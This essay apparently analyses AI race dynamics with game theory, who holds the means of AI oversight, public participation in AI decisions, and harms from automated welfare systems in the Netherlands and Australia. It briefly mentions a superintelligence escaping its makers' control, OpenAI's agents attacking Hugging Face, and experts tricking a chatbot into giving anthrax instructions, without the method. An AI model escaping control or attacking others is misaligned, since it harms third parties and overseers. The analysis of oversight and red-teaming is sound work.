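The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. If my rival slows down, I get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If my rival races, I get 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so we both race and get 1 each, although we would have got 3 each if we had both slowed down. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* says the popular race argument has this structure.

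The second game is a trust dilemma. I want to slow down if my rival does and race if my rival does, so my best choice depends on what I expect. Let *p* be the chance that my rival slows down. On average, I get:

- by slowing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- by racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

Slowing is better if 4*p* > 1 + 2*p*, so *p* must exceed one half. In the first game, the same calculation gives 3*p* for slowing and 1 + 3*p* for racing, so racing is better by 1, however likely the rival is to slow down.

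The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs I chose. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates a trust dilemma with payoffs that its text implies are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 0 for restraint alone and 1 for a mutual race. With those payoffs, slowing is the better choice if the chance that the rival also slows is greater than one in nine. In the second game, increasing the payoff for racing alone from 3 to 3.8 would raise the threshold from one half to about 83 per cent.

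More rivals also make trust harder. Suppose a developer benefits from slowing down only if its four competitors all do too, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all four slow down is only 41 per cent, so a developer that requires at least a 50 per cent chance will race, even though each competitor would probably have slowed down.

### What could change the outcome

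In the second game, a statement that raises *p* from 40 to 60 per cent changes the best choice from racing to slowing. A president who convinces a rival that his country will race regardless can change the rival's best choice from slowing to racing. In the first game, neither statement changes the best choice.

Even in the second game, though, a developer's promise to slow down is weak evidence that it will. A developer that secretly intends to race gets 3 if its rival slows down and only 1 otherwise, so it also has a reason to promise restraint. Katzke and Futerman therefore suggest a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly binds itself to cooperate if the other does. They regard a public statement as a fairly weak commitment, because a developer that breaks it loses only some credibility. Giving outsiders access that would expose a broken promise should be more convincing.

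In the first game, somebody has to change the payoffs. If a government fines every racer 2 points, the payoff falls to 2 for racing alone and to −1 for a mutual race, so slowing is better whatever the rival does. An agreement that penalises a developer only for racing while the other complies has a weaker effect. The payoff for racing alone still falls to 2, but the payoff for a mutual race stays at 1, so slowing is better only if the rival is more than 50% likely to comply. The agreement turns the first game into a trust dilemma, in which each developer still needs a reason to believe that the other will comply.

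When companies are in the same country, its government can impose the stronger kind of penalty on them. Karpf similarly says that regulation shapes market incentives. Countries have no such authority above them, so they depend much more on verification.

### Which game fits

Whether developers have a choice depends largely on how bad losing control of AI would be compared with losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all economically relevant fields. In the model, a state that races moves faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ruins both states. There is no such risk if the winner is a state that paused.

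The model measures the cost of catastrophe, *C*, against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. For two equally capable states, their formula says that a state should pause in response to a pause if

*C* > *W*(1 − e<sup>−*r*/*σ*</sup>) / 2*r* − 1

Here *r* is the 15 per cent risk and *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 for none to 1 for winner takes all. The remaining term, *σ*, is uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. A second formula gives the cost above which a state should pause even if its rival races. Putting numbers into both gives these thresholds:

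| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. In the first row, this happens if they think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, which doesn't seem extreme for a disaster that might kill everyone. But the result depends on the assumed risk. If leaders thought racing carried a 2 per cent risk instead of 15, the lower threshold in that row would rise from 1.6 to 3.5.

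Katzke and Futerman also conclude that states face a trust dilemma, but for a different reason. People who want to race usually assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that this same assumption makes the race more dangerous. A system that could defeat any superpower could also destroy its makers if it escaped their control. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Whoever controlled the system could also dominate their own country, even if that country was a democracy that had joined the race to protect democracy.

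This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the military assumption, but it doesn't show that restraint is always rational. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese system below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

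Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, have also modelled the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, gives one answer in its title, although Roussel and colleagues say its model bridges both views. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that adding shared existential risks to the model could create conditions for cooperation. The disagreement seems to be more about whether leaders expect a loss that the winner would also suffer than about game theory.

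It is hard to tell what leaders expect. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the first AI safety summit. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, little of it concerns China, and American policy has changed since then. Two of the seven researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. The New Indian Express points out that Trump, in his remark about winning, treats AI as a winner-takes-all contest, the assumption that leaves the least room for agreement. If he means it, he may be playing the first game.

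### Whether the United States and China are racing

A trust dilemma can end in a race because each side wrongly believes that the other has started one. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the rhetoric of an AI race carried its own risks, in addition to those of any race that might follow. In the second game, the rhetoric is risky because it lowers *p*.

Several researchers think talk of an AI race is exaggerated. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) did not believe that a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) was under way. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the US–China race for global dominance as largely a fiction and says the real race is among mostly American companies. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did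 not appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they feared that American policy might provoke it to start.

American companies have found the story of an AI race with China useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the story to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The next year, Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". Such warnings about China may still be right, even if the companies making them profit from them.

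Some evidence points the other way. Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though this shows one company's ambition and not necessarily the state's. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing's internal deliberations are opaque, so outsiders have to infer its intentions from public messages and rule changes. The sceptics are also fewer than they look, since Leonard Dung co-wrote three of the papers discussed here and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on the research behind Transformer's article.

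Describing a real rivalry differently does not end it. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could otherwise shape its rules and automate repression. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter.

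His questions suggest that people use "race" to mean two different things. The United States and China clearly compete over technology, trade and military power, and will continue to. The evidence that both governments are racing to build superintelligence is much weaker. The first kind of competition may justify protecting chips and research secrets, but it doesn't show that either country has to skip safety tests.

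### What a lone pause would cost

The second premise, that pausing gives up the lead, depends on how large the lead is and how long the pause lasts. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimated in late October that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. More computing power lets a country run more experiments and put more AI systems to work, so Parrack thinks pacing might slow the United States little or not at all overall. He considers three ways this could go wrong: China could pool its computing power when the United States could not, export controls could fail, or the United States could misjudge its lead and lose it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety measures people are asking for would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent.

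A single company probably has no such advantage over its closest competitor, and its investors may not be patient. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to spend up to $517 billion on computing power over eleven months. The second premise is therefore probably stronger for companies than for the United States. But OpenAI remained a leading developer after its 11-day pause in September, so the premise is much more convincing for a year-long pause than for a week-long one.

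The third premise, that a lone pause leaves the world no safer, is too strong. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a pause at OpenAI would have prevented that attack whatever its rivals did. Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 9.6 per cent, and it falls to 7.8 per cent if one developer stops. The benefit would be smaller if the others sped up in response, or if the most careful developer was the one that stopped. The main difficulty is that the company that pauses bears the losses from a decision that benefits everyone.

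### Checking on a rival

Countries that want to slow down together need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful, because a superintelligence project would need enormous infrastructure, which outsiders could monitor through energy use and supply chains. The New Indian Express is more doubtful. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance. Later treaties capped missiles, which countries could count by satellite. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering ordinary questions.

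Both can be right, since satellites may find the data centre without revealing what it is used for. Inspectors inside it could learn more, and there is some precedent for this: in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. But inspections could also reveal too much. In a well-known model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, as summarised by Roussel and colleagues, developers cut more corners on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress. Ideally, inspectors would report whether a rival was keeping to the limit without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough.

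Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips, which would widen the American lead. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a wider lead makes the leader more willing to pause but the laggard less willing, because a laggard that also pauses is almost sure to lose. The New Indian Express concludes that Amodei's essay should have said more about persuading Beijing of the danger and less about chips. Chip controls could gain time by making a racing laggard less likely to win, but they would probably not persuade it to stop.

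### People who bear the risk but do not play

Both games leave out nearly everyone. If both developers raced in the first game and left the rest of the world 10 points worse off, neither would choose differently, because their own payoffs do not include that loss. If the law made each racing developer pay 2 of those points in compensation, slowing would become the better choice for both, as with the fine. This would work only if the developer survived the disaster and could pay.

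The games also treat a country as one person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may prefer a short-term success to what is best for the country over decades. A payoff that describes the president's interests may be a poor measure of the citizens' interests.

People in countries with no frontier developer have even less influence. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* points out that many developing countries are especially exposed to biological and cyber risks from AI, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended. In the plan it criticises, these countries appear only as possible recipients of benefits.

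Not all outsiders gain from slowing down, though. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and any delay in useful research would harm patients like his father. A limit on training that exempted medical uses of existing models might protect some of them, but neither patients nor the countries most exposed to an attack are represented where companies and governments would negotiate it.

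## Who holds the means of oversight

Checking whether others keep an agreement on the pace of AI takes more than a seat in the negotiations. An overseer needs access to the model and its records, computing power to run tests, experts to interpret the results, money, and legal authority to act on the findings. A few companies and two countries hold most of these resources, and having plenty of one rarely makes up for lacking another. The public also needs a way to say which risks it will accept.

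### Access to models and records

Companies build nearly all the leading models, so outsiders mostly see what companies choose to show them. Industry produced over 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations University, which takes the figure from Stanford University's annual review of the field, the 2026 AI Index. Fudan University's summary of the same index reports that 80 of that year's 95 notable models came without training code and only 4 were fully open source.

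A researcher without the training code can query a model through its public interface, but cannot repeat the training to find the source of a fault. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reports that frontier labs no longer disclose how many parameters (adjustable numerical values) their models have, although outsiders can still estimate how much computing went into training.

Governments can see more if companies let them. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their release. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models.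 The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can discuss its methods in general without handing over training records.

Records matter more now that companies deploy agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. The booking may be correct even though the agent made a serious mistake along the way, and an evaluator would find the mistake only by reading the full list of steps. The developer usually holds that list and can limit or end an outside evaluator's access.

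### Computing power

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own most AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that their share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. The estimate converts different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip and misses some owners.

The public sector used to own a much larger share of the largest machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held about 60 per cent of AI supercomputer performance in 2019 and about 15 per cent in 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40 per cent to about 80 per cent. The real shift may be larger, because companies publish less about their machines. Public bodies can still rent computing power from cloud companies, but an evaluator may then depend on a firm whose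 models it is supposed to test.

Developers rent too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative estimates for the end of 2025, when companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide:

| Company | Owned (H100 equivalents) | Used for its own frontier AI |
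|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Probably a little under half of that |
| Meta | 2.3 million | Roughly half |
| OpenAI | Very few | About 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | Very few | Probably over 1 million |
| xAI | Most of what it used | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

Together these five developers probably used less than half of the world's working supply of computing power, but their share may grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 20 per cent between them and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40 per cent in about two and a half years. Cloud companies could in principle restrain such a developer by refusing to rent to it, but they would lose income by doing so.

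The split between countries is just as uneven. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, puts the American share of frontier computing power at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at under 5. These figures are only a rough guide to who can regulate what, because American companies also build data centres abroad.

Location matters because a state can make rules for the data centres on its own territory. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, examines how unequally this power is distributed around the world. Related research by the same three, reported in The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*, found that only 32 countries had specialised AI data centres and more than 150 had virtually no access to the computing power that modern training requires. A country that hosts a foreign company's data centre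 has only partial control over it. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet the stricter standard in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, which also requires a domestic operator.

*Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a government can be ignored when its rules matter most if it has no computing capacity to back them. Suppose a country's hospitals rely on a foreign AI service to read scans, and the regulator finds that it misses tumours in some patients. If the hospitals have no alternative, a ban would stop the scans, and the supplier knows this. The paper recommends that countries pool enough capacity to have a fallback. The argument is strongest for small countries. The EU also has little computing power, but it can threaten to shut suppliers out of a large market.

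### Money and expertise

Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department centre now called CAISI, gets $10 million. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, which is more than CAISI's annual budget every two hours.

That comparison makes the gap look worse than it is, because inspecting something usually costs much less than building it. A better measure would be whether an institute can afford adequate tests. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests may understate how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

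Two evaluators with the same access to a model can reach different conclusions about it if one can pay for more testing. Suppose the model succeeds at a certain attack in 2 per cent of attempts. An evaluator who can pay for only 10 attempts has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and will probably conclude that the model cannot carry out the attack. An evaluator who can pay for 200 attempts has a 98 per cent chance of seeing it succeed.

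Pay is another difficulty. Staff at the British institute, except for senior leaders, can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there. Even so, its roughly 100 staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. One team broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Public evaluators can evidently find serious faults without matching a developer's payroll, although they may need many more people to track every new version.

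The evidence on where AI researchers work is thinner than the evidence on chips. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), an unofficial summary, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and that they took jobs in academia rather than industry. If that is correct, it reversed an earlier trend and should help independent research, although a university job does not give researchers access to a developer's records or chips.

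Experts are also unevenly spread between countries and between men and women. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head, and that no country has made meaningful progress on the gender gap in AI talent since 2010. According to The Decoder (2026), the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by about 89 per cent since 2017. This presumably makes recruitment harder for CAISSI as well as for companies.

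### Authority and independence

Britain's institute has money, skilled staff and early access to models, but no regulatory power. When it finds a fault, it tells the company, which then tries to fix it. If the company chose to release the model without fixing it, the institute could not delay the release. The European Commission, by contrast, can have a model withdrawn from the European market, but may know little about one that a developer is still testing in California.

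CAISI has lost two leaders and some of its independence. Officials hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to two of the president's advisers. By November, AP's sources said the White House had asked officials at the centre to report to it informally. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had begun asking why.

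Critics fear that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that nobody outside government heard from would be of little use to the public. A law could make the centre's position more secure. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into statute and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money.

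Most countries have little say in international bodies. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory group, found that seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent non-UN governance initiatives it examined, while 118 took part in none. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes similar to Britain's, but having an institute doesn't guarantee a country access to models. Anthropic decided which governments could test Mythos, and it chose one besides the United States.

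### What the public knows

People can hardly object to a system if they do not know that it uses AI. Sartori and Bocca tried to measure this awareness by emailing a questionnaire to all students, professors and other staff at the University of Bologna. They received 5,391 complete responses. Of the respondents, 57 per cent were women, 77 per cent were under 30, and 8 per cent had a degree in information technology or computer science.

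The questionnaire asked whether people had come across anything about AI in the past year, and which of six familiar products, such as Google Translate and smart speakers, used it. It also asked for opinions of AI, and for reactions to the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had identified. About 76 per cent had come across the subject, but the groups differed considerably:

| Percentage who | Women | Men | No computing background | Computing degree |
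|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had come across AI in the past year | 69 | 85 | 70 | 90 |
| Identified all six products as using AI | 41 | 47 | 41 | 59 |
| Were "very positive" about AI | 16 | 32 | 15 | 45 |
| Thought an AI uprising likely within 15 years | 29 | 18 | 27 | 19 |

Growing up with the technology did not seem to help. Only 37 per cent of those born from 1997 onwards identified all six products as using AI, compared with 53 per cent of those born before 1990. The test was rather lenient, because all six products used AI and someone who believed that every computer program was AI would have got full marks.

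Sartori and Bocca acknowledge that their sample does not represent Italy, and suggest that the gender gap may partly reflect the smaller number of women with computing degrees. They collected their data before ChatGPT appeared, so the levels are out of date, but the gaps may still hold.

A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, used national samples in 25 countries. A median of 34 per cent of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47 per cent a little and 14 per cent nothing. Men and people with more education tended to have heard more. A median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China, the two countries with the most computing power.

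These gaps affect who takes part when a government asks for comments. People who have heard a lot about AI are probably more likely to respond to an open invitation, and in both surveys they were disproportionately male and highly educated. Choosing participants by lot reduces this problem, as long as people who know little about AI also accept the invitation.

### Attempts to share control

Three experiments gave people outside the usual circle some influence over AI, in very different ways.

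| Case | Who took part | What they could decide | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Which principles to propose and support for a chatbot | Anthropic trained a research model on the results and later adopted one principle |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | What to recommend to politicians | Politicians received recommendations that they were free to ignore |
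| Hollywood writers' contract, 2023 | About 11,500 film and television writers | Whether to strike and whether to accept a contract | Studios accepted binding limits on how they use AI |

Anthropic ran the first with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. Participants proposed 1,127 statements for an alternative list and cast 38,252 votes on them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half and put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about as well at mathematics and language.

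This is decent evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But the organisers decided which statements to merge or remove, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, it added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build more powerful models, or how quickly.

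The Belgian government convened its panel while it held the presidency of the EU's Council, and members met between February and April 2024. They could discuss much broader questions than the Americans had. However, negotiators had settled the main terms of the AI Act, the most important European law on the panel's subject, in December 2023, so the panel met too late to influence it.

The Writers Guild of America got more after a 148-day strike, when its members approved a contract under which studios could not require writers to use AI and had to tell them if any material they gave writers was AI-generated. The contract did not settle whether companies could train models on members' scripts, and the union reserved the right to object. The writers had more influence than either of the other groups because the studios needed their work. But the union bargained for its members, and nobody in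 the negotiations represented viewers or writers in other countries.

### Consultation without power

*Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane et al., 2020) warns of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people and then uses their involvement to make its product look legitimate. It points out that participants often do unpaid work, such as supplying data or finding faults, and that a brief consultation doesn't give them lasting influence.

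Birhane and colleagues (2022) are more hopeful in *Power to the People?*, though they too warn that companies can co-opt participation. One of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected over 300 hours of recorded speech from volunteers to build language technology. It kept control of the recordings instead of handing them to an outside company. Like the Hollywood writers, the community had something developers wanted and could refuse to supply it.

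Defenders of consultation can reply that advice is still useful. Sartori and Bocca argue that people without technical expertise should have a say in how AI is designed and deployed, partly because developers may not know which values matter to users. They mention journalists who wanted AI tools to respect truth, impartiality and originality, values that a developer focused on fluent text might have missed. Advice can also be a first step, since an organisation that publishes participants' recommendations has to explain why it rejected them.

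The reply is fair, but it gives an organisation no reason to act on advice that would cost it money. Suppose the city's benefits office asks claimants about its risk score, and they want the office to hear from claimants before suspending their payments. The office can still change nothing. If the claimants' panel could delay the score for 90 days, the office would have to negotiate. The panel could also delay a useful system for bad reasons, so the city might require the panel to publish its reasons and let the council overrule it.

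### Is it safer to leave control to experts?

Some systems are dangerous enough that wider access could cause harm. In May 2026, *New York Times* reporters watched four British experts trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, and agreed not to name the chatbot. Publishing the method would have helped anyone who wanted to repeat it. The institute keeps much of its research private, and Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because it feared cyberattacks.

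*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) makes a more general argument for limiting how many people can act alone. Suppose that ten groups each hold a dangerous model, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to release. The chance that at least one group releases its model is about 40 per cent. This can happen even if no group is reckless, because the most optimistic group can act without the others' agreement.

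This is a good argument against giving many people the power to release a model, but a weak one against giving more people the power to inspect one or object to it. Vetoes have the reverse problem. If ten bodies could each block a release, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a good one, the chance that at least one would do so would also be about 40 per cent. A city or country could avoid both problems by letting several independent bodies examine a system and requiring a majority of them to block it.

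Experts and the public may also want different things. The AI Index found that 73 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the American public. Experts may understand the technology better, but they may also be less likely to lose their jobs. Technical knowledge, such as how often a model helps with a cyberattack, doesn't settle how much risk a hospital should accept in exchange for cheaper software.

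One compromise would let cleared experts run the dangerous tests while elected representatives or a citizens' panel decide how much risk is acceptable. The decision-makers would need a reliable account of how easily someone could get the anthrax recipe and what harm might follow, but not the recipe itself. Experts would still have considerable influence through how they described the risk, so a second team should check the description. The compromise also depends on publication. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that officials should explain such decisions in public but aren't doing so. As long as CAISSI publishes nothing, an American citizens' panel would have to rely largely on what the companies told it.

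## Who bears the errors, the blame and the work

Dutch parents and Australian benefit claimants had no say in the automated systems that their governments used to check them, but the systems' mistakes harmed them. Other people take the blame when an automated system fails, or do the poorly paid work that keeps it running. These burdens tend to fall on people with little authority, which is unfair to them and may also make faults harder to correct.

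### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

For years, Dutch officials stopped paying childcare benefit to parents who had done little or nothing wrong, or demanded the money back. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026), a letter to parliament, lists practices that can now qualify a parent for compensation, such as stopping payments without looking at the individual case, asking for too many documents, or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

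One of the officials' tools was a risk classification model. The benefits agency later examined its effects in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). From April 2013 to November 2019, the model scored applications for childcare and rent benefit every month, and staff checked the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes it as a self-learning algorithm, so it used machine learning rather than a fixed rule. Staff decided who was entitled to money and could approve an application the model had scored as risky, so every selected case had a human in the loop.

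The selection was still discriminatory. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority. A 2022 analysis found that another indicator, based on age and citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

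Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the almost 93,000 applications that the model selected. The agency compared samples of these case files with files picked for checks in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated the applicants selected by the model more harshly. For childcare benefit, when an applicant did not fully answer a request for information, staff sent a reminder in 32 per cent of the cases the model selected and 7 per cent of the comparison cases. Otherwise, they reduced or stopped the benefit without a reminder.

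This result offers limited reassurance. The agency's own employees read the files, although two outside professors checked the design and results, and the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The study also did not test whether the model had selected the right people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants make equally many mistakes, but the model selects 100 people from one group and 20 from the other. If staff treat both groups alike and cut the benefit in 65 per cent of the selected cases, 65 people lose money in the first group and 13 in the second, a difference that comes entirely from the selection.

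The model was also only part of the affair. It selected more than 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the authorities had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims. By June 2026, over 20,000 parents had claimed compensation for additional damage, so the model probably did not select most of the victims.

Redress has been slow. A February 2026 letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, reports that officials had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who applied by the end of 2025. The parents they recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each, and €40,400 on average. Parents who lost more, for example because they had to sell their home, can claim for the additional damage. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the committee that first handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years. The government has moved parents to quicker routes and aims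 to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. By July 2026, half a year after one of these routes opened, about 75 parents had signed a settlement.

Compensation can also be paid by mistake. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received it. The responsible state secretary rejects this, because the agency's records show that it sent a standard letter but not whether or how a parent replied. Finding out would mean reassessing every parent, which she refuses to do because the government promised them they could keep the money. Her refusal seems reasonable, but it means nobody can say how many of the payments were mistaken.

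### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 to estimate their income in each fortnight. If the estimate did not match what the person had reported, the system automatically raised a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$1,500 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and claims benefit for the rest of the year. She reports everything correctly. The rule divides her A$15,000 by 26 and treats her as having earned A$577 in each fortnight she was on benefit, so she appears to owe money. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

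| | Dutch risk model | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Machine learning | Fixed arithmetic rule |
| What the system did | Chose which applications staff checked | Calculated a debt and raised it |
| What staff could do | Approve, reduce or stop the benefit | Correct a debt if the person supplied evidence |
| People affected | Over 80,000 selected | About 433,000 with debts |
| Period of use | 2013 to 2019 | 2015/16 to 2019 |

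The Australian figures are estimates from *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a public inquiry. It put the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, of which the government pursued almost A$752 million from about 381,000 people, often through private debt collectors. Information Age puts the number of people who received notices higher, at 526,000.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel witnesses, reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement that day, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the commissioner called income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

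According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Robodebt scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it until November 2019. The government later cancelled the debts based on income averaging and settled a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million to settle an appeal in that case.

### Why few people contest a decision

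Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. The Dutch selections led to 3,700 formal objections and 334 appeals. Staff reduced or stopped some people's benefits, and even if every objection came from this group, only about 6 per cent of its members objected.

Many Dutch applicants dropped out of the process before there was a decision to object to, so a low number of objections may not mean that most decisions were right. In the sample of childcare cases, staff wrote to 448 of the people the model had selected, asking for information, and 221 did not reply or replied incompletely. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some Australians could not respond because of disadvantage, disability or distress. The department was supposed to mark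 such people as vulnerable, and to exclude them or give them more help. It did this inconsistently, and the markers often lapsed.

Contesting a debt can also cost more than it saves. The average Robodebt debt was about A$4,000. Suppose a claimant has a 60 per cent chance of getting a debt of that size cancelled, and a lawyer would charge A$3,000. She would save A$2,400 on average, so contesting the debt would leave her worse off even though she is probably in the right. Free legal help would make it worthwhile. Without that help, she would have to gather the evidence herself, and Robodebt covered income from as far back as the financial year 2010–11. A student who had six casual employers that year might no longer have a payslip from any of them.

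Waiting is also harder for people without savings. The Dutch agency did not pay new applicants until staff had finished checking them, so a parent who needed childcare to work could lose wages before the agency made a decision. Parents who have since moved abroad may also lose benefits in their new country if it counts Dutch compensation as income or wealth.

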